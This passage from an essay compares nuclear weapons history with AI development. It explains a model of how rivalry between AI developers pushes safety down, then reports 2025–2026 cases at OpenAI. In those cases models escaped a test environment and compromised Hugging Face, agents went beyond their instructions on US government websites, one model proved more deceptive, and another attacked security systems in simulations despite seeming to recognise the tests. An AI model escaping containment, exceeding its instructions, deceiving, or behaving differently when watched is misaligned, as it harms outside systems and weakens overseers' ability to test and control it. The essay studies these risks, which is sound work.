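Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its project then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

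In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no knowledge of how capable anyone is, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. The value of winning to the team equals the chance that its project will succeed, which is its safety level. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, but this matters to the team only when it wins, which is half the time. At full safety, the gain is therefore twice the loss, so both teams cut. They keep cutting until safety reaches one half, where the gain and loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

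With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk costs each of them less, and safety falls to one fifth. The chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the average outcome worse, as the model's formulas show for the same case:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
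| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. If it falls from 1 to 0.5 and no team knows any team's capabilities, two teams have no reason to cut safety, and the risk with five teams drops to 60 percent.

The model partly fits Polaris, where a rival's apparent lead discouraged waiting. But the teams in the model choose their level of safety and know what it is. Los Alamos believed that the W52 worked, and did not decide to deliver a weak warhead to save time. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety as a possible refinement but leave it out of their calculations, and for the warheads that uncertainty was the main problem.

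The model also treats safety as a single quantity, but Livermore protected submarine crews from an accident with a device that made the weapon less reliable. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and only at the moment of victory, whereas warheads from both laboratories sat in the stockpile for years and their faults emerged slowly. The model has no authority that can stop a team, as the services did when they restricted the B28, and no rule that takes away the teams' means of checking.

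Finally, the teams in the model are never mistaken about one another, whereas American officials believed in a missile gap that did not exist. In the version of the model where everyone's capability is known, the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. Had Eisenhower's officials been sure of the American lead, they might have given Livermore more time, even though in the model knowing everyone's capability makes the average race more dangerous.

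### Schedules and safety tests at AI companies

AI companies have both shortened safety tests and let test results delay their products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months in the past. The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards its models need. The new version allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This reasoning resembles the race model, in which one team's lower safety gives the others a motive to lower theirs.

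That summer, by contrast, the company twice postponed a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, it planned to let anyone download. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it needed more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*.

Larger delays followed in 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the intrusion until a week later. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response. OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on hold. It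 acknowledged "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

The slowdown was short. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large run on 28 August and that the new model, Astra, would be available soon. Its rival Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on "market pressures and how hard it is to verify alignment internally", where alignment means getting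 an AI system to behave as its makers intend.

In late September OpenAI paused training again after some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump nevertheless ruled out "putting on brakes". He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. In 1958, fear of being behind kept the Polaris date in place. Trump reached much the same conclusion while believing his country was ahead, although in the race model a known lead allows a country to be cautious.

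Days later OpenAI cancelled a release altogether. It dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task.

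The news broke a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users were already promising to move to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that such decisions should not be left to private companies, because their competitors may not show the same restraint. The AEC's laboratories also certified their own weapons, but in 1959 the armed services could restrict a bomb whatever its designers thought.

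In both the GPT-6.1 decision and the case of the Los Alamos weapon that waited for tests to resume, a bad result outweighed a schedule. But the moratorium barred the weapon designers from testing. In 1959 the designers of the W52 knew exactly which experiment would settle their question, and when they finally ran it, the yield showed that they had been wrong. OpenAI could test its models whenever it liked, but its testers were limited by time and by what their tests could measure.

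The earlier GPT-6 Astra shows how much measurement matters. OpenAI had set traps in a simulated environment to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. On 28 September, after Astra's release, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations the model had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but according to Jackson, the institute still found the behaviour worrying, partly because Astra also attacked targets it had described as real.

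The two sets of tests put the model in different situations, so both results may be correct. More time might not have reconciled them, because OpenAI would still have needed to think of the situations in which its model misbehaved. The closest nuclear parallel is the safety tests of 1955 to 1958, before the moratorium. The laboratories were free to run as many as they could afford, but some results were falsely reassuring because the designers had set off the explosive at the wrong point.
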